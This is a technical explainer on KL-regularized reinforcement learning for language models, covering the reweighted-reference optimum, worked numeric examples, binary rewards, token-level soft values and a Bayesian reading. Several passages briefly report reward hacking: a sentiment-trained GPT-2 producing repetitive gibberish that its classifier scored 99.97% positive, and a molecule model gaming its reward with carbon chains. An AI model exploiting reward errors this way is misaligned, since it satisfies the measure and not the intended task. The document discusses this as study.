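# The closed-form optimum of KL-regularized reinforcement learning, and whether training reaches it

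## What does KL-regularized reinforcement learning optimize?

KL-regularized reinforcement learning changes a language model's behaviour after its initial training on text. It scores each answer the model produces and makes high-scoring answers more probable, with a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. Developers have used it to turn text predictors into chat assistants. The best possible result has an exact formula, which is rare in machine learning. It is the starting model's distribution over answers, reweighted by the exponential of the score. The formula does not depend on the course of training, which suggests that all runs on the same problem head toward the same optimum. It is harder to tell whether they reach it, because the model generates its own training data.

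### Answers, policies and rewards

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. If "Paris" has probability 0.8 after some question, and stopping there has probability 0.9, then the one-word answer "Paris" has probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over complete answers to each prompt. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called a policy and written π, where π(y) is the probability of answer y.

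Treating the whole answer as the unit simplifies the problem. Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that in the usual set-up for language models, prompts come from a dataset, the answer counts as a single action, and it does not determine the next prompt. By contrast, when a learner balances a pole on a cart, each action changes the situation it faces next. Training a language model therefore only has to find one good distribution over answers for each prompt, though this description fits long conversations less well.

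The reward r(y) is a number that represents how good answer y is. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it comes from a reward model, a second network that imitates human judgments. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked labelers to pick the best of four continuations of a passage, then fitted a network whose scores made those picks probable. About 5,000 choices were enough for simple stylistic tasks, and they used 60,000 for summaries. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check. In Lambert's examples, a program checks whether the final answer to an arithmetic problem is 77, or whether a Fibonacci function passes a set of unit tests. A correct answer typically gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0.

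### The training loop

Training repeats a short cycle. The software draws answers from the current policy, scores them, and changes the network's weights so that the better answers become more probable. For an answer y, the basic policy-gradient step is

Δθ ∝ (r(y) − b) · ∇ log π(y)

Here θ is the weights, and ∇ log π(y) is the direction in weight space that raises the probability of y fastest. The baseline b is typically an average reward. Each step makes an answer more probable if it scores above b and less probable if it scores below. The rule works because π(y)·∇ log π(y) equals ∇π(y), so averaging r(y)·∇ log π(y) over the policy's own samples gives exactly the gradient of expected reward. Subtracting a baseline leaves that average unchanged and makes individual steps less noisy.

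This kind of training is on-policy, meaning that the current version of the model generates the answers it is trained on. Supervised fine-tuning instead uses a fixed set of example answers.

### Measuring drift

The penalty needs a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference policy π₀, which is usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence,

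KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) · log(p(y)/q(y))

It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and it depends on their order. Suppose a prompt has just two possible answers, A and B. The reference policy gives A probability 0.9 and B probability 0.1, while the trained policy gives each 0.5. With natural logarithms,

KL(π‖π₀) = 0.5·log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5·log(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51

KL(π₀‖π) = 0.9·log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1·log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

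When one distribution is being trained and the other stays fixed, the reverse KL (the first line here) averages over the trained distribution's samples, and the forward KL averages over the fixed distribution's samples. They differ most at the extremes. If the trained policy drops B altogether, the reverse KL is only 0.11, while the forward KL is infinite. If it drops A and always answers B, the reverse KL rises to 2.30. The reverse KL penalty is therefore small for abandoning an answer that was rare under π₀ and large for concentrating on one. If π₀(B) were exactly zero, giving B any probability would make the reverse KL infinite.

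KL-regularized training uses the reverse form, KL(π‖π₀), which is convenient to estimate because the answers already sampled during training can be reused. The estimate requires only log π(y) − log π₀(y) for each answer y. Since the log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, many implementations apply the penalty at each token and add the reward at the end.

### The objective

Training then seeks the policy that maximizes

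J(π) = E[r(y)] − β·KL(π‖π₀)

averaged over the prompts in the training set. The first term is the expected reward of answers drawn from π. The second is the cost of drift, and the penalty coefficient β sets its price: how much reward one unit of divergence must bring in to be worth having. In the two-answer example, let B be correct, with reward 1, and A wrong, with reward 0.

| Probability of B | KL(π‖π₀) | J at β = 0.1 | J at β = 0.5 | J at β = 2 |
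|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (the reference policy) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.24 | −0.52 |
| 1 | 2.30 | 0.77 | −0.15 | −3.61 |

Of these three policies, always giving the correct answer scores highest on the objective when the KL penalty coefficient is small, the even split scores highest when it is moderate, and the unchanged reference policy scores highest when it is large.

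Ziegler and colleagues trained on a modified reward, r(y) − β·log(π(y)/π₀(y)), which gives the same objective. It holds the policy back because it falls as an answer's probability rises above its starting value. With β = 0.5, B starts with a modified reward of 1 and A with 0, so training makes B more probable. By the time the two are equally probable, B's modified reward has fallen to 0.20 and A's has risen to 0.29, so the next step makes A more probable.

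Without the KL penalty, the policy that maximizes expected reward puts all its probability on the top-scoring answer, or on several if they tie. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Poor exploration and faulty rewards make the collapse worse but don't cause it. Even with a perfect reward and every possible answer explored, the optimal policy would give no probability to a second-best answer, however good.

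### Where the penalty came from

KL-regularized reinforcement learning is older than large language models. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a small recurrent network on melodies from 30,000 songs, but 63% of the notes it produced were in excessively repeated runs. They turned rules of composition into a reward (stay in key, resolve leaps, repeat motifs) and trained the network further, with a penalty for divergence from a frozen copy of the original. Repetition nearly disappeared, and listeners preferred the new melodies. A version trained on the rules alone drifted so far that its choice of notes was essentially random when measured against the original network.

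Jaques and colleagues wanted to preserve what the network had learned from real songs and keep its output varied. They also distrusted their own reward, since hand-written rules capture only part of what makes a melody good. A second experiment, on drug-like molecules, showed the same problem. The model learned to produce long chains of carbon atoms because these scored well, and the researchers had to patch the reward. They drew their mathematics from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent receives reward and is penalized for deviating from some default behaviour.

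Ziegler and colleagues applied the KL penalty to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, using rewards learned from people. As in the earlier work, they used the penalty to preserve randomness in the output and to keep the policy producing text that the reward model could score meaningfully. In their style tasks, the penalty was also part of the task, because labelers judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent. When they rewarded positive sentiment without the penalty, the model produced the same string for every prompt they printed, beginning "These These These sound flowed instantly". The sentiment classifier rated such text 99.97% positive. Adding a bonus for randomness, without keeping the policy close to a model of real language, still produced gibberish.

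A bug in the same project shows what each of the two terms does. It reversed the reward but left the model tied to natural language. After training overnight, the model wrote fluent text of the kind that labelers had been told to rate lowest.

The usual justification for the KL penalty is still that a policy trained on a learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces the penalty for this reason. Most RLHF systems still include it as of 2026, according to Lambert, though many recipes for training reasoning models switch it off.

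### One optimum, many routes

On-policy sampling makes the training data depend on the learner. If training on the earlier two-answer prompt starts from the reference policy and draws eight samples per step, the first batch has a 0.43 probability of missing the correct answer B. All eight rewards are then 0, so the reward does not move the policy. A run that does draw B raises its probability, which makes B more likely to appear in the next batch. After a few steps the two runs have learned from different data, and each difference leads to further ones. With thousands of prompts sharing one set of weights, one would expect the finished model to depend on the path training took.

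The objective depends only on the policy and on π₀, r and β, which stay fixed in the basic set-up. For any β above zero, exactly one distribution maximizes it, the reweighted reference policy π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Without the KL penalty, the optimum may not be unique. If a hundred different answers are correct, every way of dividing the probability among them earns the full reward, so the division must depend on something else, such as the order in which training happened to find them.

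The objective has a single optimal distribution, but a training run may not reach it. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference policy, which could not happen if they had all reached the optimum for a shared reward. Because of this variation, in some experiments they adjusted β during training to hold the divergence at a chosen value. They also estimated the optimum directly, for a 124-million-parameter model with a known reward, by sampling many continuations from the reference policy and reweighting them. After two million training samples, the trained policies earned clearly less reward than the optimum at the same divergence, but more training closed most of the gap. This suggests that training slowly approaches the optimum, though the evidence covers only one small model and only modest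 divergences, where the estimate was feasible.

Whether training reaches the optimum determines how much we need to know to predict a trained model. If it does, the starting model, the reward and β are enough. An auditor could in principle sample from the starting model, reweight the samples, and learn how the trained model answers the training prompts without observing the training. If training stops elsewhere, the auditor also needs to know which answers turned up early, how large the steps were, and when training ended.

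The Alignment Forum essay *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* discusses the issue more generally, defining path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of the training process. When path dependence is strong, a check halfway through training is good evidence about the finished model and an early correction is likely to last, but two laboratories that follow nearly the same recipe may produce models that behave differently. When it is weak, both these differences and early corrections disappear, and researchers can reason in terms of priors and updates without tracing each step of training. The essay is mostly agnostic about which case holds. One commenter would bet on almost no path dependence in current architectures, while another observed that different seeds often give quite different results in reinforcement learning.

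If training reaches the exact optimum, KL-regularized reinforcement learning falls on the weak side of that divide, but only for the prompts in the training set. The objective has no term for any other prompt, so two models could behave identically on the training prompts and still differ on others.

Because the target is fixed, Korbak and colleagues distinguish two ways a developer can fail: choosing the wrong target, through a bad reward, or choosing a good one and failing to approximate it. These failures have different remedies. A reader of the forum version, *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, asked whether alignment researchers should therefore spend most of their effort on the target distribution and less on guarantees about how training approximates it. That would be sensible if training reliably came close to its target.

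## Where does the formula for the optimum come from?

For any one prompt, rearranging the objective gives a constant minus β times the reverse KL divergence between the policy and the reweighted reference policy. The best policy is therefore the reweighted reference policy, where this divergence is zero. During training, the divergence measures how far the current policy is from that optimum.

### The derivation

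Call the reweighted reference policy the target, and write it π*:

π*(y) = π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z, where Z = Σ π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β)

The sum runs over every possible answer to the prompt. Taking the logarithm of the first equation and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β·log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β·log Z

The expected reward and the KL penalty are both averages over answers drawn from π, so the objective is a single average:

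J(π) = Σ π(y)·[r(y) − β·log(π(y)/π₀(y))]

Now replace r(y) with the expression above. The term log π₀(y) appears twice with opposite signs and cancels, which leaves

J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*)

Z depends on π₀, r and β but not on π, so changing the policy affects only the second term. That term is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise. Therefore π* is the only maximizer, and the maximum value is β·log Z.

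The argument rests on the fact that KL divergence is never negative. The proof uses the inequality log x ≤ x − 1, which holds for every positive x, with equality only at x = 1. Setting x = π*(y)/π(y) and averaging over π shows that −KL(π‖π*) is at most 1 − 1 = 0, and that it reaches 0 only if the two distributions agree on every answer. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives the optimum from this fact alone, along with several results that usually need separate, more complicated proofs. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) reports not having found the identity in the literature on this kind of reinforcement learning, even though Korbak and colleagues had reached the same equivalence for language models in 2022 through variational inference, a method of approximating one distribution with another.

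The algebra confirms the formula without explaining why anyone would think of an exponential. Calculus does that. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) takes this route, maximizing J with a Lagrange multiplier, a device that here keeps the probabilities for each prompt adding up to one. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero gives

r(y) − β·log(π(y)/π₀(y)) = c

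with the same constant c for every answer. The left side is the modified reward on which Ziegler and colleagues trained. At the optimum all answers have the same modified reward, so moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing. Solving for π(y) produces the exponential, and c turns out to be β·log Z. In the earlier two-answer example with β = 0.5, the two modified rewards meet at c ≈ 0.25, when the correct answer has probability 0.45.

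### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers (poor, good and excellent) with rewards 0, 1 and 2. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. At β = 1 the exponential multiplies these by 1, 2.718 and 7.389, giving weights of 0.700, 0.680 and 0.369. The weights add up to Z = 1.749, and dividing each by Z gives the target.

| β | Poor | Good | Excellent | Expected reward | KL(π*‖π₀) | β·log Z |
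|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 1.38 | 1.11 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.99 | 1.70 |

The identity is easy to check at β = 1. The unchanged reference policy has no KL penalty, so J is its expected reward, 0.35. The identity gives the same value, since log Z is 0.559, KL(π₀‖π*) is 0.209, and 0.559 − 0.209 = 0.35. A policy that always gives the excellent answer has a reward of 2 and a KL penalty of 2.996, so J = −0.996. Its KL divergence from the target π* is 1.555, and 0.559 − 1.555 = −0.996.

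As β falls, the good answer first gains probability and then loses it. An answer becomes more probable than under the reference policy when its reward exceeds β·log Z. At β = 1 this threshold is 0.56, so the good answer's reward of 1 is enough. At β = 0.1 it is 1.70, and only the excellent answer's reward exceeds it. *Soft Policy Optimization* treats β·log Z as a "soft" value of the reference policy. As β grows, this value falls toward the average reward of the reference policy's answers, here 0.35, and as β approaches zero, it rises toward the best available reward, here 2.

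The reward and β enter the formula only through the ratio r/β, so doubling every reward changes the target in the same way as halving β. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the target, because it multiplies Z and every weight by the same factor.

### The shortfall of any policy

Subtracting J(π) from its maximum turns the identity into a measure of failure. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *GIST*, use it to decide which answers are worth training on, and state it for any policy whose KL divergence from the reference policy is finite:

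J(π*) − J(π) = β·KL(π‖π*)

This divergence, KL(π‖π*), measures how far the policy still is from the target, whereas the KL penalty measures how far it has moved from its starting point. In the three-answer example at β = 1, the policy is 0.209 short of the maximum before training.

The identity also holds when training can choose only among a limited set of policies, such as those a particular network can represent, and the target is not among them. As Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, the policy in that set with the highest J is the one with the smallest reverse KL divergence from the target. Maximizing the penalized reward is therefore the same problem as matching the target distribution as closely as the set allows, although the closest match may be poor.

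The target also has the smallest KL divergence from π₀ of any policy with the same expected reward. A policy with the same reward and a smaller divergence would have a higher J, but the target already maximizes J. In the three-answer example, always giving the good answer yields a reward of 1 at a divergence of 1.39. The target at β ≈ 0.76 mixes all three answers and also yields an average reward of 1, at a divergence of only 0.47. This is why Ziegler and colleagues could compare their trained policies with the optimum at the same divergence.

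Using the shortfall in practice requires estimating Z, the average of exp(r(y)/β) over samples from the reference policy. Rare answers can dominate that average. At β = 0.5, the excellent answer contributes more than half of Z, although it appears in only one sample in twenty.

### When the formula holds

The derivation needs β to be above zero, because without the KL penalty several policies can tie for the maximum.

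It also needs Z to be finite. Dymetman notes that this is automatic if there are finitely many answers or if the reward has an upper bound. When neither holds, Z can be infinite. Suppose the reference policy has exactly one possible answer of each length n, with no limit on n, and produces it with probability 1/2ⁿ. If the reward is n, a policy that always writes the n-token answer scores n − β·n·log 2. With β = 1 this is about 0.31·n, which grows without limit as n increases, so there is no best policy. Real systems cap the length of answers, which rules this out.

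The third condition is that the policy can take any distribution for each prompt, independently of the others. The full objective averages J over prompts, so if the choices are independent, the best overall policy uses the best distribution for each prompt. A neural network uses the same weights for all prompts, so improving its answer to one may change its answer to another. The network then falls under the limited-set case, where the best policy is the one that matches the targets most closely on average.

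Under these conditions, an answer with zero probability under π₀ also has zero probability under π*, whatever its reward. Networks that compute token probabilities with a softmax never assign exactly zero, but an answer with a one-in-a-billion probability under π₀ needs a reward about 21β higher than that of a nearly certain answer to become equally probable under π*.

### Equal rewards preserve the odds

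Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes Z and leaves a relation between two answers to the same prompt:

log(π*(y)/π*(y′)) = log(π₀(y)/π₀(y′)) + (r(y) − r(y′))/β

The log-odds of two answers is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) gives a rearranged form of the formula, in which the difference in reward between two answers equals β times the change in their log-odds from the reference model to the optimum. If two answers have the same reward, their log-odds don't change, whatever the value of β.

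Suppose the good answer in the example can be worded in two ways, with reference probabilities 0.20 and 0.05. Their target probabilities are 0.31 and 0.08 at β = 1, and 0.28 and 0.07 at β = 0.5. The total changes, but the ratio stays at four to one. The optimum therefore keeps the reference policy's probability ratio between any two answers with equal reward. This means we can test a trained model without knowing Z or β. If training has changed the ratio between two equally rewarded answers, it has not reached the target.

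The same relation limits what we can prove with the formula. Any trained policy π that gives some probability to every answer π₀ can produce is the exact optimum for the reward β·log(π(y)/π₀(y)), as substituting that reward into the formula confirms. Such a policy can therefore be described as a reweighted reference policy whether or not training succeeded. Judging whether training succeeded requires a comparison with the reward used in the run.

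### Right-or-wrong rewards

When the reward can only be 1 or 0, the sums over answers collapse. Let p be the reference policy's success rate, the probability that it answers correctly. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman gives Z and the target's success rate s as

Z = (1 − p) + p·exp(1/β), s = p·exp(1/β)/Z

In terms of odds, s/(1 − s) is exp(1/β) times p/(1 − p). The penalty coefficient thus sets a single factor by which the odds of success grow, whatever the starting point. Solving for β gives the coefficient needed for a chosen success rate:

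β = 1/[log(s/(1 − s)) − log(p/(1 − p))]

The KL cost of getting there is the divergence between two coin flips with success probabilities s and p:

KL(π*‖π₀) = s·log(s/p) + (1 − s)·log((1 − s)/(1 − p))

If the reference policy succeeds one time in ten and the goal is nine in ten, the odds of success must rise from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81. That requires β ≈ 0.23 and results in a KL divergence of 1.76 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) from the reference policy. The table compares other starting points.

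| Reference success rate | β for a success rate of 0.9 | KL cost in nats | Success rate if β = 0.228 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.15 | 3.82 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 1.76 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | infinite | 0 | 1.00 |

Dymetman argues that β is hard to interpret for this reason and that developers would do better to specify the success rate. Two laboratories that use the same β on models of different strength are aiming for different success rates. The same problem arises within a single run, because prompts differ in difficulty while β is usually the same for all of them. At β = 0.228, the optimum still fails more than half the time on a prompt that the reference policy answers correctly 1% of the time.

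### The filtered model

As β approaches zero, the factor exp(1/β) grows without limit and the probability of a wrong answer goes to zero. The correct answers all have the same reward, so they keep their relative odds. The limit is the reference policy conditioned on being correct, which assigns probability π₀(y)/p to a correct answer y and 0 to a wrong one. Dymetman calls this the filtered model. One can sample from it without training by drawing answers from the reference policy and discarding the wrong ones, which takes ten draws per correct answer on average if p is 0.1.

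Many policies are always correct, and the filtered model is the closest of them to the reference policy. For any policy q that gives only correct answers, π₀(y) is p times the filtered model's probability, so

KL(q‖π₀) = KL(q‖filtered model) + log(1/p)

Among models q that always succeed, the filtered model has the smallest KL divergence from the base model. That divergence is log(1/p), where p is the base model's success rate. When p = 0.1, perfect accuracy therefore requires a finite divergence of 2.30 nats, only 0.54 nats more than a success rate of 0.9 requires.

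At β = 0, all policies that are always correct score the same, including the filtered model. For a small positive β, the filtered model scores higher than the others, but only slightly. Suppose there are a hundred correct answers, all equally probable under the reference policy, and β is 0.01. A policy that always gives the same correct answer diverges from the target by log 100 ≈ 4.6 nats, but it scores only 0.046 below the target, where a correct answer earns 1. A policy can therefore get a nearly perfect score while never giving 99 of the 100 answers. In a small training experiment by Dymetman, a network that could not represent the target collapsed in this way.

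Reverse KL cannot use the filtered model itself as a training target, because KL(π‖filtered model) is infinite for any policy with a chance of a wrong answer, however small. For a wrong answer, the ratio inside the logarithm has a zero denominator. The divergence is therefore infinite even for the exact target at every positive β. The forward KL divergence from the filtered model to the target is finite because it averages only over correct answers. It equals −log s, which is 0.11 at a success rate of 0.9 and falls to zero as s approaches 1. Training with reverse KL can thus still lead toward the filtered model through a sequence of targets with smaller and smaller β.

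### One token at a time

The formula assigns probabilities to whole answers, but a language model has to choose tokens one by one, before the reward is known. To see what the optimum requires at each step, let s now stand for a prefix, meaning the prompt and the tokens written so far. Let Z(s) be the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways in which the reference policy might complete that prefix. Adding up the target's probabilities for all answers that begin with s, and doing the same after one more token a, gives the rule for the next token:

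π*(a|s) = π₀(a|s)·Z(sa)/Z(s)

Here sa is the prefix with the token added. Multiplying these ratios along a complete answer cancels every intermediate Z and recovers the original formula. The soft value of the prefix is V(s) = β·log Z(s). The optimal policy gives a token more probability than the reference policy does if the token raises the soft value, and less if it lowers it. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derive the same relation from the Bellman equations, which express the value of a state in terms of the states that can follow it.

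For example, the reference policy, with its success rate of 0.1, might open 80% of its solutions with "Suppose" and get 5% of those right, and open the other 20% with "Let" and get 30% of those right. At β ≈ 0.23, a correct answer has weight 81 and a wrong one has weight 1. The average weight is 0.95 + 0.05·81 = 5 after "Suppose", 0.7 + 0.3·81 = 25 after "Let", and 9 before the first word.

| First token | Reference probability | Z after the token | Target probability | Success rate afterward under the target |
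|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Suppose" | 0.80 | 5 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| "Let" | 0.20 | 25 | 0.56 | 0.97 |

The optimum makes "Let" the more common opening, even though the verifier never grades the first word, because answers that begin with "Let" are more often correct. Correct answers all receive the same reward, so their odds relative to one another don't change, and "Let" begins 60% of them under both the reference policy and the target. Its overall share rises only because correct answers have become more common.

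Control theorists worked out this structure before anyone applied it to language models. Kappen (2005), in *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems*, studied how to steer a noisy system. The lowest expected cost from any state is −λ·log of an average of exp(−cost/λ), taken over the paths the system would follow without steering. The noise level λ plays the role of β. Kappen traces the logarithmic transformation to the physicist Schrödinger. Todorov (2007), in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, considered a controller that can change a system's transition probabilities, with a penalty equal to the KL divergence from the uncontrolled ones. The optimal probabilities are again the original ones reweighted by an exponential, and the exponentiated values satisfy a linear equation. In the example above, that equation is 9 = 0.8·5 + 0.2·25. Researchers fine-tuning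 language models largely rediscovered these results, according to the history in Dymetman's note on exponential families.

Linearity makes soft values unusually easy to define. *Q♯* (2025) emphasizes that the optimal soft value depends only on how rewards are distributed across the reference policy's completions, because adding a token to a text has a deterministic outcome. One could therefore estimate it for any prefix by sampling completions from the model before RL training. In most reinforcement learning, the value of a state depends on the policy that will act from there on, which changes during training.

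However, the average reward of those completions is not enough. For example, suppose that at β ≈ 0.23 one prefix always leads to a reward of 0.5, while another leads to 0 or 1 with equal probability. Their average rewards are equal, but Z is 9 for the safe prefix and (1 + 81)/2 = 41 for the risky one. The optimum makes the risky prefix more probable because the policy can still choose later tokens that lead to the higher reward.

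No adjustment based only on the next-token probabilities can reproduce the optimum, because the optimum also depends on what can follow each token. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, prove this for a case where the reward is the model's own log-probability for the answer. With β = 1, the target is then the square of the reference distribution, rescaled to add up to one. Squaring and rescaling the probabilities of each token in turn gives a different distribution. Suppose two first tokens are equally likely, and one has a single possible continuation while the other has ten equally likely ones. Squaring token by token leaves the first tokens at 0.5 each. Under the target, the token with a single continuation has weight 0.5² = 0.25 and the other has 10·0.05² = 0.025, so their probabilities are about 0.91 and 0.09.

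An optimal policy's next-token choices must therefore all reflect a forecast of later reward. Errors in these forecasts add up across the answer because, as Huang and colleagues note, the KL divergence between two policies is the sum, over positions, of the average divergence between their next-token distributions. For the shortfall, the average is over prefixes that the current policy produces. If a policy in the example kept the reference policy's first-word probabilities but chose every later token optimally, its shortfall would be 0.06, all of it due to the first word. Equally bad forecasts after a prefix that the policy almost never produces would add almost nothing to the shortfall.

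## In what sense is this Bayesian updating?

The formula for the target has the same form as Bayes' theorem, which multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by its likelihood (the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true) and rescales the results so that they add up to one. The reference policy π₀ takes the place of the prior, and exp(r/β) takes the place of the likelihood. For any reward with an upper limit, we can define an event whose probability is proportional to exp(r/β), and the target is then exactly the Bayesian posterior given that event, though whether the event means anything depends on the reward.

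### The event behind the update

Korbak and colleagues assume that rewards are zero or negative, so that exp(r(y)) lies between 0 and 1, and treat it as the probability that answer y counts as "optimal". In their example, the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, Bayes' theorem gives the distribution over answers once we know that the answer passed this test:

p(y | pass) = π₀(y)·exp(r(y))/Z

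Here Z is the probability that an answer drawn from π₀ passes. For other values of β, the reward is divided by β first.

The three-answer example from the previous section had rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Subtracting 2 from each reward gives −2, −1 and 0 and leaves the target unchanged.

| Answer | Prior | Probability of passing | Prior × probability of passing | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.70 | 0.135 | 0.095 | 0.40 |
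| Good | 0.25 | 0.368 | 0.092 | 0.39 |
| Excellent | 0.05 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.21 |

One could run this as a procedure by drawing an answer from the reference policy, keeping it with the probability in the third column, and otherwise discarding it. The kept answers follow the target exactly, and each takes about 4.2 draws on average. The posterior describes which answer was drawn, given that it was kept. It doesn't express doubt about which answer is best, since the rewards here are known exactly and the target still gives the poor answer 40% of the time.

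Training approximates the same distribution by variational inference. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, so for any policy π

log p(pass) = log Σ π(y)·[exp(r(y))·π₀(y)/π(y)] ≥ Σ π(y)·log[exp(r(y))·π₀(y)/π(y)]

The right side is the objective J at β = 1, which statisticians call the evidence lower bound. In the example, log p(pass) is −1.44 and the untrained reference policy scores −1.65. The difference of 0.21 is the shortfall found earlier. The reward function contains all the evidence from the start, and the gradient steps are only a way of computing the posterior, so a policy halfway through training need not be the posterior for half the evidence.

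*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) restates this Bayesian interpretation, taking as the prior a model already fine-tuned on demonstrations. RLHF usually starts from such a model, so the "prior" often reflects a good deal of human preference before any reward is used.

Separating the choice of target from the method of approximating it is useful in practice. A developer who wants a chatbot never to swear can give every answer containing a swear word a weight of zero and leave the relative odds of the other answers unchanged. The developer can then approximate that target by training or by rejecting bad samples, and can use samples to check whether the target is any good before training a model on it. When the forum reader mentioned earlier asked whether the target deserved most of the attention, Korbak was unsure of the best split but thought the target was more neglected,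 since people rarely treat it as something they can write down and analyse.

Korbak and colleagues go further and conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for this kind of training. They argue that reward maximization collapses without the KL penalty, and that methods outside reinforcement learning that match a target distribution work about as well as reinforcement learning with the penalty. One such method, generative distributional control, minimizes the forward KL divergence. The claim about collapse looks weaker now that many recipes for reasoning models omit the penalty, although other features of those recipes may still keep the policy near its starting point.

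### Is a reward a log-likelihood?

With a right-or-wrong reward and β ≈ 0.23, a correct answer has 81 times the weight of a wrong one. The target is what we would get by conditioning on approval from a checker that passes every correct answer and one wrong answer in 81. As β approaches zero, the checker's error rate does too, and the update becomes ordinary conditioning on correctness, which gives the filtered model. The developer's choice of penalty sets this error rate, so it doesn't measure the accuracy of the real verifier, which may make no mistakes at any β.

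A developer can also make the reward a log-likelihood. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, in *Interactions with other approaches* (2023), suggest asking people how probable it is that an output has some property and using the logarithm of their estimate as the reward. At β = 1, the target is then the reference policy conditioned on that property, as people judge it. Where this isn't possible, they recommend at least bounding the reward, which limits how far the update can go.

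Rewards learned from comparisons are harder to interpret. In the usual model, a labeler prefers y to a rival y′ with probability 1/(1 + exp(r(y′) − r(y))). This is a real likelihood, but it is not proportional to exp(r(y)). If we condition on beating the "good" answer in the example, the three answers pass with probabilities 0.27, 0.50 and 0.73, and the posterior is 0.54, 0.36 and 0.10. The target at β = 1 is 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21. The two match only if the rival nearly always wins, because the chance of beating it is then almost proportional to exp(r(y)). KL-regularized training on a preference reward at β = 1 therefore amounts to conditioning on beating such a rival, which no labeler observed. Labelers also don't always agree with one another. Korbak and colleagues cite projects in which labelers agreed on 68% and 72% of comparisons.

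Statisticians have a looser notion of updating that covers such cases. In 2016, Bissiri, Holmes and Walker argued that when no likelihood is available, one can rationally update beliefs with a loss function by multiplying the prior by exp(−loss). Setting the loss to −r/β gives the target. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) follows this approach in calling the target a Gibbs posterior and exp(r/β) a pseudo-likelihood.

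A central requirement in generalized Bayes is coherence, which means the result should be the same whether the evidence arrives all at once or in pieces. KL-regularized training meets this requirement if each stage uses the previous stage's optimum as its reference policy. Suppose a developer trains to the optimum on reward r₁, takes the result as the new reference policy, and trains to the optimum on r₂ with the same β. The final policy is proportional to π₀·exp((r₁ + r₂)/β), the same as if the developer had trained once on r₁ + r₂ or reversed the order of the stages. If the second stage instead keeps π₀ as its reference, its target is proportional to π₀·exp(r₂/β), which doesn't depend on the first stage.

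*Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) describes alignment as a series of such stages, in which the posterior from one stage becomes the prior for the next. However, training twice on the same reward, with the reference updated in between, squares the factor exp(r/β), as if a second, independent piece of evidence had arrived.

### What fixes the strength of the update?

In ordinary Bayesian inference, the likelihood has a natural scale, so the evidence determines how far beliefs should move. In KL-regularized reinforcement learning, the developer sets that scale by choosing β. Hubinger and colleagues describe a strong KL penalty as a modest update and no penalty as an infinite one, which treats the reward as absolute truth. A reader of their essay suggested that the weak penalties common in practice are like updating on a pretend dataset that contains each example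 50 times. This matches the algebra. Since exp(r/β) is exp(r) raised to the power 1/β, setting β = 0.02 counts the same evidence 50 times.

With any positive β, the log-odds of two answers stop moving at the optimum, so the KL penalty at least keeps training from counting the same reward forever. *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, a forum essay, points out that many policy-gradient methods can update any number of times on a single kind of rewarded event. If a model earns reward for mentioning weddings, each mention makes the next more likely, without limit. The essay proposes an altered update with an effect similar to the KL penalty's, in which a fixed reward moves the policy a fixed amount from its starting point. The altered update avoided collapse in tests with neural networks, but it was unclear whether it converges.

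Korbak and colleagues concede that their account gives little guidance on choosing settings such as β. They also concede that it doesn't explain why, in RLHF experiments by Bai and colleagues, expected reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model throughout training.

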